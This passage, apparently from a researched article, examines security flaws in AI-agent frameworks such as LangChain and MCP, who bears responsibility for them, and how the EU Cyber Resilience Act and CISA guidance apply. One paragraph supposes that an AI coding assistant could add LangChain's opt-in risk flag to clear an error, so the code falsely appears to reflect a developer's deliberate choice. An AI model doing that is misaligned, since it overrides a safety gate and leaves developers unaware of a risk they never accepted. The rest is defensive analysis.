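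LangChain also limits which reports it accepts. Its *Responsible Disclosure* excludes issues that affect its users "without a LangChain-controlled vulnerability". Its program on Intigriti, a platform for reporting flaws, excludes issues in "the developer's own code rather than in the framework itself". LangChain paid a bounty for the report on its serialization flaw, which needs an application to pass along untrusted input, so these rules don't exclude every flaw of that kind.

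Model Context Protocol's maintainers divide responsibility in a similar way. They accept reports of injection, leaked tokens and authentication bypasses in the specification or the official SDKs. For local servers, their policy is that the SDK "does not defend either peer against a malicious counterpart".

Both policies make sense when the mistake is clearly on one side. They work less well when a default and an ordinary application choice together cause the harm, as with MCP's local commands. LangChain left the checking to application developers. According to flyingpenguin, FastMCP replied that starting a program was "by design, per the MCP specification", and Cursor replied that the user has to accept the change. Each answer is defensible, but a developer who relied on all three products could reasonably have thought someone else was checking.

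The MCP project has acknowledged a related gap. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, its proposal to change the standard, warns that applications that install a local server with one click can run the server's command without the user's review or consent, and that the existing specification did not address this. The user approval that Anthropic cited in its reply to OX is little protection if the application does not show what it will run.

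### The case for blaming developers

Many of the flaws did no harm until a developer did something unusual or careless. LangGraph's search was safe until an application let outsiders control the filter, and the missing website check in MCP's kits mattered mainly on local servers with no login. In the products that had a command box on a public web page, the developers had put it there, not an MCP kit.

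Maintainers had often warned people, too. The documentation for LangChain's data-frame agent includes the warning "Do not use this code with untrusted inputs" and an instruction to use a sandbox. Langflow's code had a similar warning about automatic login. Developers who ignore a clear warning have chosen to take the risk, and maintainers cannot be expected to disable every tool that someone might misuse.

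Popular frameworks also attract more scrutiny. LangGraph has over 50 million downloads a month, according to Porat. A researcher can get a bounty, a CVE and a conference talk from a flaw in LangGraph, but usually nothing from a mistake in one wholesaler's purchasing agent. Public records could therefore show mostly framework flaws even if developers' mistakes caused most of the damage.

Finally, some teams used the same tools safely, including GitHub and two teams in Liu and colleagues' study that ran the model's code in the user's browser. If every team had the same defaults and only some were exposed, skill must have made a difference.

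These arguments are persuasive for the customer database without a login, applications running with administrator rights, and data-frame agents that developers put on public pages after LangChain added the flag. They are much weaker for LangChain's serialization flaw and Semantic Kernel's search filter, where the dangerous step was part of an ordinary feature.

Warnings help only developers who read them and understand how they apply. From November 2024, MCP's specification required servers to check where web requests came from, but the project's own TypeScript and Python kits left that check off by default for more than a year. If developers working on MCP itself missed a written requirement, it is unrealistic to expect thousands of outside developers to follow every warning.

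Researchers found so many framework flaws because the frameworks received greater scrutiny. That scrutiny does not explain why the flaws existed, and it is no reason to dismiss a flaw that the maintainers have confirmed and fixed.

The teams that stayed safe show that skill matters, but they were few in Liu and colleagues' sample, and the rest included people building public products. A default that is safe only for unusually careful developers is a poor choice for software with millions of users, unless a safer default would make the software much less useful.

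### Code written by AI assistants

The argument about skill depends on developers understanding the code they deploy. The purchasing manager might describe the agent she wants to a coding assistant and run whatever it writes. If the assistant leaves out a login, the omission has little to do with her programming skill. OX's researchers told ITPro that "Developers are not security engineers" and that AI tools now let people with limited expertise deploy far more projects. They offered no measurements, but the change is obvious enough.

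AI assistants do not always mention a dangerous setting. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) describes a programmer who asked for help writing a file. The programmer's code also contained `verify=False`, which turns off the check that a website is genuine, and none of the models tested mentioned it. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which people with AI assistants wrote less secure code but were more confident in it.

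An opt-in flag may be especially weak in this situation, because an assistant trying to clear LangChain's error could add the flag itself. The code would then look as though a developer had deliberately accepted the risk, even though no person had made that decision.

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found that none of the models it tested used unsafe functions to load saved data. They used functions restricted to simple types, such as text and lists, and avoided obsolete methods for hashing passwords. Assistants seem to do well where programmers already have a well-known safe option. But an assistant that followed normal practice by using LangChain's official loading functions would still have produced code with the serialization flaw.

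Assistants may have more trouble with rules specific to one framework. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025) tested them on Chrome extensions and found serious security gaps in complete programs. Some advanced models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, sometimes introduced more vulnerabilities than their predecessors. Both models are now old, but a newer assistant trained before October 2026 would still have no information about Langflow's change to its login default unless it checked the release notes.

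AI assistants could also reduce the importance of defaults. A good assistant can check an entire application for missing logins and unsafe flags, which few beginners would do. But someone has to ask for that review or build it into the assistant, so this protection depends partly on the assistant's own defaults.

### CISA's program and the Cyber Resilience Act

Policymakers have mostly sided with those who want safer products. In April 2023, CISA and partner agencies in several countries published guidance on software that is secure by design and by default. They argued that manufacturers should take responsibility for their customers' security. They wanted manufacturers to supply a safe product and a "loosening guide" that explains the risks of relaxing its security settings, instead of a hardening guide that lists the settings a customer must change to be safe. By that standard, Langflow's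 documentation is still largely a hardening guide.

In March 2024, CISA and the FBI urged software makers to eliminate SQL injection by using parameterized queries. That May, CISA launched a voluntary pledge whose goals included reducing default passwords and entire classes of vulnerabilities. CISA could not fine companies that signed the pledge and missed the goals.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must supply these products with a "secure by default configuration", unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a custom-made product. Products must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. The fine for breaking these requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of the manufacturer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

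The act, as adopted in 2024, takes effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| December 10, 2024 | The act enters into force |
| June 11, 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| December 11, 2027 | Most other requirements, including secure defaults |

Under this timetable, a manufacturer already has to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, but it does not yet have to make the product secure by default.

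The act would not always hold the framework's maintainer responsible. People who publish free software outside any commercial activity are exempt. Foundations that support open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties and do not face fines. The Linux Foundation might fall into that group for MCP, while a company that sells a product based on its own framework is more likely to count as a manufacturer.

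A company that builds an agent with LangChain and sells it in the EU would normally be a manufacturer too. It would have to check the components it uses, including free ones, and ship the agent with safe settings. If it found a vulnerability in LangChain, it would have to tell LangChain's maintainers and share any fix it had written. The wholesaler, which built its purchasing agent only for its own staff, would not be a manufacturer because it never put the agent on the market.
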